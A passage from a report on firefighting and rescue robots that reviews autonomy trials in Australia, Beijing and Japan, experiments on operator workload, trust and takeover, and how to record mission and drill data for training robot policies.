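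Direction also saved time, though not always. The directed teams found their first object after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for the robots alone, and they covered about 11 percent more ground. In the first pair, the directed team found its fifteenth object after 18.5 minutes, while the robots alone needed more than 27 minutes. In the last pair, however, the robots alone found all 16 objects nearly four minutes sooner than the directed team.

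Robinson and colleagues also report that safety-related events were about a third less frequent with an operator in charge. There were only two events with an operator and three without, so this is very weak evidence of a difference.

The robots sent back pictures of possible objects, and a person had to check each one. This took longer when the operator was also directing the robots. An operator doing both took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a picture and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds when the operator only had to watch. The extra delay could matter if the object were an injured person. Some of the difference may come from the order of the missions, since the operator always did the directed run first and had already seen many of the objects when the second run began.

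Operators can also do damage by taking control from a robot. One operator recalled that during an earlier run in a cave, the operators lost confidence in the robots' autonomy, took control and rolled the robots over. Experiments on operators' attention and trust help explain such mistakes.

What the study calls full autonomy is closer to supervised autonomy because it still needed several people. Someone confirmed every find because the detection software raised many false alarms. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot, and staff placed the radio relays in advance because the software could not determine where to drop them.

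The directed missions also involved little remote operation. Operators drove a robot by hand for only about two minutes out of 30, and for 70 percent of the mission the robots carried out tasks or followed priorities that the operator had set. The experiment therefore compares autonomy with and without human direction, and a fire service can't use it to judge whether either would beat a robot that a person drives for the whole mission.

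Both operators were experts with about 100 earlier runs each, a limitation that Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. A firefighter with a few hours of practice a month might add less to what the robots can do alone, or interfere with them more often.

### The firefighting contest in Beijing

Searching mostly requires a robot to move and look. The firefighting event at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing tested whether robots could also use their hands. It took place outdoors at a fire brigade's base, several days before the Games officially opened on August 22. *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (闫, 2026) reports that the Games attracted 666 teams and 2,056 robots and put new emphasis on workplace tasks.

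Each robot had 30 minutes to complete three tasks in order, and the judges had to pass each task before the robot could start the next. *机器人关阀门扑明火* (Beijing Daily, 2026) describes a maze of white boards with bricks and timber in the way as rubble. Robots lost points for hitting a board or leaving the course.

The robot first had to find two boxes that represented hazardous substances and send back pictures to identify them. Most robots managed this fairly easily. Next, it had to find and close three open valves of different types, which the organisers had selected at random. Firefighters then lit a fire in a drum, and the robot had to find an extinguisher, aim it and spray until the fire was out.

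The extinguisher caused the most trouble. It weighed 4.5 to 5 kilograms, more than most humanoid robots can hold in their grippers. One robot crouched beside it, tried several times to grasp its handle, and knocked it over, which ended the run.

The winning robot, the G2 from the Chinese company AgiBot, avoided the problem with an extra part on its wrist. The robot used this part to hook the extinguisher and lower it into a tilted holder on its base, as the team explained to Ziniu News (2026) in *消防应急，图书馆整理…*. Like the rope loop at the German chemical plant, this was a simple attachment that people had designed for one job, and it worked because the team knew beforehand what the robot would have to lift.

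Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, reports that the event had 23 teams and that 12 competed on Sunday, August 16, of which three finished. Beijing Daily refers to more than 20 teams and two days of runs, and its short report *机器人灭火，难在哪？* places firefighting runs on August 17. The 12 teams were therefore probably those that competed on the first day, which leaves up to 11 for the second. The reports do not say how many of those finished, only that few teams overall got as far as putting out the fire. The known completion rate is therefore three out of 12 on the first day, not three out of 23.

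Rain and changing light made the first day harder. A robot from the company UniX AI finished in time, but it moved more slowly than a firefighter and needed two attempts to line up its hand with the extinguisher. Its team had programmed it to try up to three times and to stop if it saw white smoke after the first attempt. That rule is sensible in a yard with one burning drum, but at a chemical plant the white cloud might be steam or a leaking gas, and the robot would stop too early.

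### How autonomous the Beijing robots were

Teams could choose full autonomy or remote operation. To encourage autonomy, the rules limited a remotely operated robot to half the points on each task, out of a total of 300. Sun saw team members in virtual-reality headsets adjusting their robots remotely shortly before their runs. Other teams told Beijing Daily that sunlight and flames interfered with their operators' view through the headset, so at least some teams used remote operation during the event. Nobody has published how many teams chose each mode.

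The winner appears to have relied on remote operation. AgiBot's technicians told Ziniu News about a system that turned an operator's body movements into commands for the whole robot. It also let the robot yield slightly on contact, so the operator did not have to avoid every bump. 胡 (2026), in *能灭火还能整理书，智元精灵G2摘得人形机器人运动会“场景赛”两枚金牌*, confirms the gold medal but does not say how the team controlled the robot.

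If the team operated the robot remotely throughout, it can have scored no more than 150 points, so no autonomous robot can have scored more than that either. If the three tasks also carried equal weight, an autonomous robot that completed the first two without penalties would have scored 200. Under these two assumptions, no robot found the boxes and closed all three valves by itself without penalties, even though the rules awarded double points for autonomy. The published reports do not settle either assumption, but the conclusion fits their description of a sharp rise in difficulty at the valves.

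The same company's robot did better autonomously at an indoor event, where robots had to clear a path through an untidy office, open a window, and take out and connect a barrier tape. Zhidongxi (2026), in *金牌奖牌双第一！*, reports that the G2, entered jointly with South China University of Technology, completed all these tasks autonomously. The account relies heavily on information from the company, but it is plausible because the objects were lighter than an extinguisher and the robot did not have to deal with rain or flames.

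Opening the window was still a test of control. Zhou Bozhen, a member of another team, told Xinhua (2026), in *清障排险、开窗布防*, that the arm has to adjust its force and position continually as the window slides instead of simply pulling. Zhou expects robots like these to work in chemical-plant accidents. Although the contest rewards autonomy, Zhou described people using remote operation to switch off power where nobody can arrive in time.

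Several participants valued the contest for its data. Jin Chenran represented the Tiangong team, whose robot completed only one of the three firefighting tasks. He told Sun that every real-world failure is valuable because the team can study why the robot failed to recognise an object or planned the wrong path, then use the data to improve its algorithms and train its models. On the day of the contest this was still a plan, without results. A failed autonomous run shows what went wrong but may not show what the robot should have done, so a person usually has to provide some correction before the robot can learn a skill from it.

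### Japan's self-driving fire robots

The Japanese system for petrochemical fires has much more limited but more mature autonomy. Its water cannon and hose-laying vehicle navigate by satellite and laser using rules written by engineers, so their driving does not improve with use at more fires.

Programmed autonomy has advantages for a fire service because test results stay valid until an engineer changes the software, and it is easier to find out why a run failed. The disadvantage is that engineers have to anticipate the situation. They can do this reasonably well for a drive along plant roads they have already mapped, but much less well for a valve that a fire has bent.

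Mitsubishi Heavy Industries presented the cannon and the hose-laying vehicle in 2019. Both use the chassis of a small farm buggy, and the cannon can deliver 4,000 litres of water or foam a minute. That year, Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency placed the system, called Scrum Force, with the fire department of Ichihara, a city with a large petrochemical complex on Tokyo Bay. It is unclear whether the system has fought a real petrochemical fire since then. Such fires are rare, and a single system in one city could go many years without a suitable one. Its missions would therefore provide almost no training data, while its programmed driving can be ready on the first day.

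### A contest for the crews

The fourth national skills competition for China's hazardous-chemical rescue teams opened in Puyang, Henan Province, on October 13, 2026, with 17 events over four days. One new, optional event was a fire in a crude-oil storage tank. The Beijing News (2026), in *无人机+消防机器人协同作战，原油储罐火灾这样处置*, reports that crews scouted the tank with a drone and then sent in a robot to fight the fire with foam, without going near the tank themselves. Liang Xiangsheng, a referee, said the event tested how well team members could control the drones and robots.

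A high score in this event is evidence of a crew's skill but only weak evidence of a robot's autonomy. The event is still useful for staged autonomy because it can show what trained crews achieve by remote operation. The German mission could not show this because researchers were at the controls. If the organisers published every crew's times and errors, fire services would have a baseline for judging an autonomous function. A robot that places foam by itself should do at least as well as a trained crew on the same tank.

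### What staged trials leave out

None of these trials put a robot in thick smoke and severe heat. The fire in Beijing burned in a drum in the open air, and the Brisbane course had no fire. Smoke blocks cameras and scatters the light from laser sensors, and the robots in both trials depended on such sensors to find their way or recognise things. Rain and sunlight caused trouble in Beijing, so results would probably be worse inside a burning building. A remote operator would lose the camera picture too, so it is hard to predict whether smoke would widen or narrow the gap between autonomous and human-operated robots.

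Failures also have less serious consequences in a contest than in a real mission. In Brisbane, observers walked behind the robots and stopped them before they damaged themselves or anything else, and staff could sometimes fix the problem and restart a robot. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that similar errors could end a real mission. In Beijing, a robot that knocked over an extinguisher lost its chance of a medal, but a robot that hit a pipe in a chemical plant could start a leak. Contest points do not distinguish well between a robot that stops harmlessly and one that fails dangerously, the distinction a fire service needs most when deciding whether to hand over a task.

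Layout may matter even more. The operators in Brisbane did not see the course before their first run each day, but they knew what sort of obstacles to expect. One said after an early mission, "I feel like I've seen it all at this point." With an operator in charge, the organisation's robots found 90 of 96 objects (94 percent) on the artificial course. In four earlier cave runs, its robots and operators found only 16 of 44 (36 percent), although they had twice as long. The caves were different in many ways, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that a good score on a built course is weak evidence of how well robots will do elsewhere.

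The Beijing teams also knew that there would be two boxes, three open valves and one extinguisher, and that they should close the valves. At a burning plant, the robot might find forty valves, some of them stuck or already closed, and the fire might have burnt off their labels.

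## Experiments with operators: workload, trust and taking back control

When a robot starts doing a task by itself, its operator goes from driving it to supervising it. The operator then has less to do, but usually knows less about what the robot is doing and has to take over just when something has gone wrong. Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, support this fairly well. Researchers disagree about whether it also holds for trained professionals, and none of the main experiments tested firefighters.

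### From driving to watching

To choose each command, an operator driving a robot to a valve has to judge how well the tracks are gripping, how close the nearest pipe is and how far the arm still has to reach. A supervisor of an autonomous robot can watch the same camera picture without working any of this out. If the gripper then slips off the handwheel, the supervisor has to find out where the arm is and which action the robot was carrying out before choosing a command.

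The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to a person. That person has to watch for long periods, which people do badly when little happens, and then handle the situations that were too difficult for the automation. These situations take more skill than routine work, but the operator no longer does the routine work that kept the skill fresh. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

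Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. They had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then made the program fail. The people who were slower to decide after the failure also had lower *situation awareness*, meaning knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely happened because people process information less actively when a machine makes the decisions.

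Poor awareness probably explains only part of poor performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

### More automation and worse failures

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues doubt that any degree of automation (DOA) can help in normal use and do no harm when it fails. They see a trade-off, which they call the "lumberjack effect", in which a higher DOA improves routine performance but makes failures worse, as a taller tree falls harder.

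The group's evidence is its 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, with Linda Onnasch as lead author. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes that could be combined, so the group ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and the results from worst to best. It then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. Tau runs from −1, which means that the result got worse with every step up in automation, to +1, which means that it improved with every step.

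| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Tau measures how consistently results move in one direction, so a value of −0.34 could mean that operators lost two seconds or twenty after a failure. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In two experiments, workload rose strongly with automation, perhaps because supervising a machine can also be hard work.

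Of the 18 experiments, the one by Li, Wickens and colleagues is by far the closest to valve work. Participants controlled a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal situations. More automation improved routine performance and reduced both workload and awareness, with the maximum tau for all three.

The harm was greatest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing actions for them. In six experiments that crossed this line, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The second value seems to rest on only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a failure. If it is right, it is bad news for staged autonomy, because moving from assisted operation to supervised autonomy crosses roughly the same line.

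### Whether trained crews have the same problem

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, do not think we can learn much about professionals from experiments on students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four found no relation between automation and routine performance, one found a strong benefit with airline pilots, and one found that performance got worse.

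This is a fair criticism of the evidence for the lumberjack effect, but it provides little evidence against the effect itself. Jamieson and Skraaning's own table shows that only one of the four experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran a more realistic test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, in which licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness increased with automation, but the researchers found neither the expected change in workload nor worse performance after a failure.

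Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The failure was a plant valve that would not close, while the automation that guided the crews through their procedures kept working.
- The awareness test asked which plant measurements were important, which an operator can know without knowing their current values.
- The crews' own ratings agreed with the lumberjack effect.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference.
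- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

The first objection matters most for a robot in a chemical plant. If a tank starts to leak while the robot is working normally, the supervisor is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, and automation may even help by leaving more time to think. But if the robot's software steers it into a pipe, the supervisor has to correct the machine that was doing the work. The nuclear experiment provides no evidence about this second case, which is the one a fire service has to worry about when it hands over a task to a robot.

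### Knowing when to step in

In January 2026, Jiang and colleagues published an experiment on when people interrupt a robot that is exploring by itself. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO and Monash University in Australia. Eleven had little or no background in robotics, 11 knew some robotics but not this simulator, and five were experienced.

Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The experiment used the maps and control screen from CSIRO's entry in the Subterranean Challenge. The robot ran into trouble, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking points on the map for the robot to drive to, and the run then stopped. The robot's movements up to that point were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour. The researchers later simulated what the robot would have done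 with each person's instructions and measured how much ground it covered.

Novices stepped in earliest. More experienced people waited until the robot was nearly stuck, which gave it time to recover by itself. The experienced group also sent it away from the trouble spot more reliably. In one tunnel, the other participants tended to direct the robot into the narrow passage where it would get stuck.

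The robot covered more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone. Help from novices made no reliable difference, and some of it made things worse. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8 and higher than the intermediate group's 4.2, though only 19 people answered that question.

These results are suggestive at best. The statistical tests treated each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. For ground covered, Jiang and colleagues also report a p-value below 0.001 between some pairs of groups, which is hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.036 for all groups compared together. The experienced group had five people, so one unusual person could change its average substantially.

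Operators who interrupt the robot too soon score worse when success is measured by ground covered. Beside a reactor, however, stopping too late could cause a leak, whereas a needless stop wastes a minute. A fire service might therefore prefer the novices' timing, although it would still have to teach them where to send the robot.

Participants never had to drive the robot themselves, so the experiment is about noticing a problem and giving a sensible instruction. It does not measure how long someone needs to regain manual control.

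### Two operators and a shared screen

*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment with 16 people, most of them master's or doctoral students, working in eight pairs. In each pair, one person drove a ground robot with an arm and the other flew a drone inside a simulated copy of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in Austria. Neither robot acted autonomously.

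The drone had to find a radiation source, which the ground robot then shut off by turning a valve. Next, the two robots had to find a dummy and bring it to safety. Neither operator could finish the mission alone, because only the drone had a radiation sensor, only the ground robot had an arm, and the robots had to stay close together to keep in radio contact. Each pair of operators did the mission in three arrangements.

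| Average result | Side by side, shared screen | Apart, shared screen | Side by side, separate screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 seconds | 352 seconds | 385 seconds |
| Collisions per run | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay at handoffs between operators | 6.6 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |
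| Workload rating | 38 | 58 | 42 |

The operators' workload ratings on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, rose sharply when they were apart, and skin-sensor and heart-rate readings also suggested a heavier load. Their trust ratings fell. Separate screens slowed the pairs down and caused more collisions but did not clearly raise workload or reduce trust, perhaps because people sitting together could still ask each other what was happening.

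These differences are large for a change of furniture and screens, and they were consistent enough to be statistically significant with only eight pairs. But some of the benefit could come from extra camera views rather than from sharing. The shared screen also showed views from three fixed cameras in the plant, while operators with separate screens saw only their own robot's camera. A burning plant may not have those extra cameras.

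Kenan and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated robots and non-expert operators limits how far their results apply to real missions. Turning the valve took a single click once the arm was in range, so the experiment left out the hardest part of the job that the German team did by remote control. A fire service could easily apply the practical lesson by seating the robot's driver next to the drone pilot and letting each see the other's view.

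### People who follow a faulty robot

A supervisor will keep interrupting a robot they trust too little and fail to stop one they trust too much. The best-known experiment on excessive trust in an emergency involved people a robot was guiding, not the robot's operators.

In an experiment by Paul Robinette's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a meeting room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While participants were in the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

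Robinette, Li and colleagues report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that all 26 participants in the main test followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly shortly before. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives a total of 42 volunteers, so the other 16 presumably took part in smaller follow-up tests. In one of these, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two of six people squeezed past the furniture into the room, two waited beside the robot, and two left by the emergency exit.

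Participants who followed the robot to the back exit might reasonably have thought it knew where the fire was. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because going in made little sense, but that evidence comes from only six people. Everyone in the main test followed the robot, so we cannot tell from that test whether the robot's earlier mistakes had reduced people's trust.

Later work supports the finding in part. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, repeats that people tend to follow a robot in an emergency whatever mistakes it has made, and adds that many factors remain unexplored. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated emergency in which the robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more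 likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions.

Simulations without a realistic emergency have given a different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot guide. Georgia Tech notes that people in simulations of this kind stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Real smoke and a real alarm may make people more willing to follow a robot, or people may find it easier to reject one on a screen.

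The novices in the Australian experiment also tended to trust the robot too little, since they interrupted it early. This may be because they had been told that the robot could get into difficulty and that their job was to help, whereas the volunteers in the smoke were trying to get out of a building. A firefighter supervising a robot would have a job more like the novices' but stress more like the volunteers', so neither experiment shows how much firefighters would trust it. Overtrust is a more direct concern for workers inside the plant, who might follow a robot to find the exit when it is heading for a valve.

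### What could happen to a fire crew

Skill decay is a serious risk for fire crews, but it would come mainly from changes to their drills rather than from autonomy itself. Crews get so few real missions that drills already provide most of their driving practice. If a fire service starts using its monthly practice hours for supervising the robot, crews could within a year or two lose the ability to drive it through a narrow doorway, and they might not have a mission in that time that would reveal the loss.

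The laboratory experiments give little indication of how fast crews would lose their manual skills. Most participants learned a new task and then lost the automation soon afterwards, so their difficulties probably came more from poor awareness than from fading skill. A fire service could measure this loss by timing crews on the same manual course every few months.

To take over, an operator must notice that something is wrong, work out the situation and give a correct command. Nobody seems to have measured how long all three steps take with a firefighting robot. The handoff delays in the nuclear simulation, which averaged 7 to 17 seconds, are a rough guide. In that time, a robot moving at one metre a second would travel 7 to 17 metres, far enough to hit something in a pipe-filled corridor. However, those handoffs were between two people already busy with the mission, and a supervisor who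 had been looking elsewhere would probably take longer.

A robot therefore cannot depend on an operator to rescue it quickly. It has to start its fallback before the operator takes over, so that the operator has time to understand what happened.

Supervising several robots makes this harder. Kenan and colleagues note that research often assumes one operator for many robots, while real missions usually assign at least one person to each robot. The expert operators in the 16 Australian search missions directed three robots at once, but took longer to check the pictures the robots sent back.

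The more robots one operator supervises, the more often several need help at once. Suppose each robot needs help for two minutes in every ten, at random times. Two or more would then need help at the same moment about 10 percent of the time with three robots, and about 34 percent of the time with six. In a real fire, the problems would not be independent, because thick smoke or a lost radio relay could stop every robot at once. The operator would then have the most to do while receiving the least information. One person might still manage several robots if each could wait safely, which is easier for a robot scouting a car park than for one cooling a tank with a water cannon.

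### Whether better design and training would help

Defenders of supervised autonomy can reply that crews could avoid these problems with better screens, drills on failures, and more use of assistance before moving to autonomy. Each suggestion is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited.

In lecture slides published by NASA, Wickens argues that displays showing the automation's state clearly can reduce the harm when it fails. The 2014 meta-analysis found no such benefit, but it included too few experiments to rule one out. The shared screen in the nuclear simulation improved awareness among people who were driving. It would be risky to assume that a good display helps a supervisor who has stopped paying attention as much.

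A robot could also ask for help. Most of the Australian participants preferred this to deciding for themselves when to step in, and novices were especially keen. It would work well when the robot can detect that it is stuck. In one of the four tunnels, however, the robot went back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of into a new one, and only a few participants noticed. A robot won't ask for help with a mistake it doesn't detect, and supervisors who have learned to wait for a request may be even less likely to catch it.

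Some indirect evidence supports drills. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let participants practice with failing automation beforehand, so the losses it found were among unprepared people. The licensed nuclear crews, who were much better trained, showed no loss, but their automation never failed. A fair test would train one of two groups of firefighters with surprise failures, then make the robot fail for both groups after twenty uneventful minutes.

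The evidence best supports assistance short of autonomy, though even that evidence is mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared many ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Partial automation seemed a promising way to keep people involved. The later meta-analysis found no safe middle level, because each step up in automation appeared to add some risk. It did support leaving people a part in choosing and carrying out actions, which for the valve would mean assisted operation.

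Experience with cars suggests caution, because a driver who only has to supervise the steering may look away. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed results from earlier studies. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and some found about the same workload as in manual driving.

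Assisted operation also leaves the fire service dependent on one operator per robot and a working radio link.

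## Studies of robot data: what missions and drills can supply for training

Real missions alone will probably supply too little data to train a firefighting robot. Four robots might record about 40 hours a year, while the largest open collections of robot data hold more than 3,000 hours. Drills could supply several times as much data as missions, and crews can repeat a task in a drill until they have enough examples. The number of hours is also a poor measure of the data's value, because a robot can learn bad habits even from recordings in which the operator completed the task.

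### What a recording has to contain

Imitation learning needs to pair what the robot sensed at each moment with what the operator did next. *LocoManiLab* (2026), which describes a test system for humanoid robots, gives something close to the minimum: the operator's commands, the robot's measured joint states and pictures from its own camera. For a valve beside a burning tank, a useful recording would contain more:

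- colour and thermal images and laser scans, all timed by the same clock
- gas and temperature readings from around the robot
- joint positions, the force on the arm and the speed of the tracks or wheels
- the operator's commands, the picture on the operator's screen and any spoken advice
- the outcome, such as how far the valve turned, and the reason for any failure

Datasets can easily omit the commands sent to the robot. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, lists the contents of many recent datasets, including eleven from 2026. Three of those eleven include joint states but no commands. Engineers can estimate a missing command from how the joints moved next. This works fairly well for an arm on a table, but less well for a tracked robot in rubble, which may slip instead of moving as the operator intended. None of the eleven datasets includes thermal images or gas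 readings.

Someone also has to decide whether the task succeeded. In *LocoManiLab*'s simulations, software ends a recording when the robot meets set conditions, but on the real robot the operator judges when the task is complete. The flowmeter at the German chemical plant was a better check because it measured the result directly.

Combining several sensors takes careful preparation. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk, 2026) describes a box of sensors for finding people in rescues, built by the same Darmstadt group that drove the robot at the plant. Its laser scanner turns 20 times a second, while the colour camera takes 15 pictures and the thermal camera 30. Software matches their readings ten times a second, with a typical error of less than 10 centimetres for a moving person. To work out where each sensor was pointing, the researchers made a board with heated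 markers that the laser and both cameras could detect. A fire crew could not do this calibration on the way to a fire, so the box would have to stay calibrated despite the shaking of the truck.

### From the robot to the training set

If the robot at the German plant had carried a sealed box like this one, the sensors would have produced about 65 megabytes of uncompressed data a second, or 39 gigabytes over the ten-minute drive. An ordinary solid-state drive can easily store that much, but the robot's low-bandwidth radio could not have sent it. The full recording would have had to stay on the robot, and the radio would have carried only video for the operators.

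The robot should log when each command arrives, and the control station should log when the operator sends it. The difference between the two times is the delay. The station should also save the picture it displays, because an operator may have been reacting to a frozen image while the robot's camera recorded a clear one.

After the mission, the crew has to recover the drive from a robot covered in acid and soot. A sealed, removable case for the drive would let them do this without opening the robot's electronics. If the robot is lost, the recording is lost too, and recordings of some of the most informative failures may have been lost this way. Joint states and commands take up little space, so the robot could send them by radio as a partial backup.

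Engineers then cut the recording into tasks and label them. For Kramer and colleagues' dataset, software grouped laser points into possible people, tracked them and suggested labels, which the researchers corrected. This produced 19,700 labelled moments with about 52,000 boxes drawn around people. Adding a label such as "approached the wrong valve" would take more knowledge than drawing a box around a person, and perhaps an interview with the operators while they still remembered the mission.

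The last step is to check the recordings. For *RoboDojo* (2026), a test of general-purpose robot policies, four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, and people inspected all 1,800 recordings for completion, quality and consistency. This was manageable because the recordings averaged about 36 seconds, but a recording of a two-hour fire would take much longer to review.

### How the controls affect the recording

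*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on data quality. The study's website belongs to AgiBot, whose robot won the firefighting contest in Beijing. The team had records of 207,030 hours of data collection across about 20,000 tasks, but it used them mainly to see what kinds of task the robots did. Its findings about quality come from much smaller experiments, mostly with 30 trials per condition.

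Better controls made operators faster. In one task, they picked an object off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when they used the hand controllers for every part of the robot, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and the operator's headset controlled the head and wheels. Operators who have to switch between controls tend to pause, and the recording includes those pauses.

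Delay had a larger effect. In a simulation, operators took about 13 seconds to reach a 2-centimetre target. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds doubled the time to 26 seconds, and 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62 seconds, because people overshot, waited for the picture and corrected themselves. Each setting had only ten trials, but the effect is large and has an obvious cause. Radio relays around a burning plant could easily add this much delay.

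The robot's stiffness mattered when an object restricted the arm's movement. An arm that yielded to contact opened a door in all 30 trials, while an arm that held strictly to its commanded position succeeded in 83 percent. In sample recordings, the peak force was 34.6 newtons with the yielding arm and 120.5 with the stiff one. A valve restricts the arm much as a door does, and the rope loop at the German plant provided some of the same flexibility.

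Operators reported discomfort after an average of 62 minutes with an ordinary screen and 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset, over nine sessions each. The headset average leaves out two sessions that ended after 3 and 8 minutes; including them lowers it to about 16 minutes. For a fire that lasts several hours, crews would need either screens or operators taking turns.

### What a policy learns from a flawed recording

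The Maniformer team then trained versions of π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on recordings with different faults. In one experiment, the robot had to pick up a block outside its view with the nearer hand. When operators already knew where the block was, the policies trained on their demonstrations chose the correct hand about half the time, no better than guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 trials, although it finished the task in only 60 percent.

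A recording of the German mission would have had this problem. If it left out the advice that the plant's crisis team gave the operators, it would show the robot choosing one valve among several for no visible reason, and more recordings of the same kind would not explain the choice.

A policy also copies unnecessary movements. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, replacing 0 to 80 percent of them with ones that contained pauses and detours. The policies reproduced about 90 percent of the added distance, and the one trained on the most detours took 29 percent longer than the one trained on none. Some pauses are useful, though, so deleting every slow recording would be a mistake. The team recommends keeping movements made to gather information.

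The team tested the effect of calibration errors by adding false offsets to the zero positions of the joints in recordings of a robot handing over and inserting a test tube. When a quarter of the demonstrations had correct readings, the policy succeeded in 67 percent of trials, about the same as the 63 percent with entirely correct data. When none had correct readings, success fell to between 20 and 27 percent. When the robot running the policy was itself miscalibrated, it failed all 30 trials. A robot that has hit a wall or been repaired therefore needs a calibration check before it acts by itself, even if its training data were good.

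All these policies did simple indoor tasks, and the team acknowledges that it tested only one type of policy, sometimes with a single training run. The effects may differ in size for a tracked robot at a fire, but the conclusion that a successful task can produce a poor demonstration probably applies there too, because it follows from how imitation learning works.

### Giving operators feedback while they record

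Correcting bad habits during data collection would take less effort than finding them afterwards. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens system that scores each demonstration from 0 to 10 and gives the operator feedback on what to change. It measures how often the robot nears the limits of its movement, how jerkily it moves, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how long the robot stands still. An AI model also estimates progress from images of the task.

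The researchers compared the system with an expert on 100 recordings, 72 of successes and 28 of failures. The system flagged 26 as failures and was right about 24. It missed four, some because objects blocked the camera's view, which would happen often in a damaged building. It took 43 seconds to assess a recording, or about 20 if it started during the task, while the expert took 15. The system could be useful where no expert is available.

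The test of the feedback involved only three novices, who used a humanoid robot to pass an object from one hand to the other and drop it in a bin. The person who received feedback succeeded in 87 percent of 30 attempts, compared with 67 and 53 percent for the two who did not. Individual differences could easily explain the gap, since one of the novices without feedback was the fastest of the three. Success meant no more than three errors, and the system that gave the advice apparently also counted the errors, so the operator may partly have learned to score well on that system's measure. Narayanan and colleagues did not test whether policies trained on the higher-scoring demonstrations worked better.

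A fire service would also need different scoring rules. The German operators had no driving assistance and had to proceed with "extreme caution", according to Lichtenfeld and colleagues. Rules that penalise standing still could give low scores to the driving that was safest beside an explosive reactor.

### Why emergency recordings are unusual

A fire service gets one attempt at each emergency, whereas a data-collection team can put the same block on the same table 100 times. The next emergency may also require a completely different machine, like the inflatable robot at the South Korean battery store.

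How operators drive also depends on the emergency. An operator who thinks someone is trapped may rush and hit things, while one working beside a reactor may drive slowly. If engineers mix both kinds of recording without labelling the circumstances, the policy cannot learn when each way of driving is appropriate.

Failures are rarer in the recordings than in reality. Commanders keep robots away from jobs that look hopeless, and a robot that gets badly stuck may never bring its data back. Even if the recording is recovered, it may end with the robot still stuck and not show how to free it. Crews could supply the missing part in a drill by putting the robot in the same position and recording how they free it.

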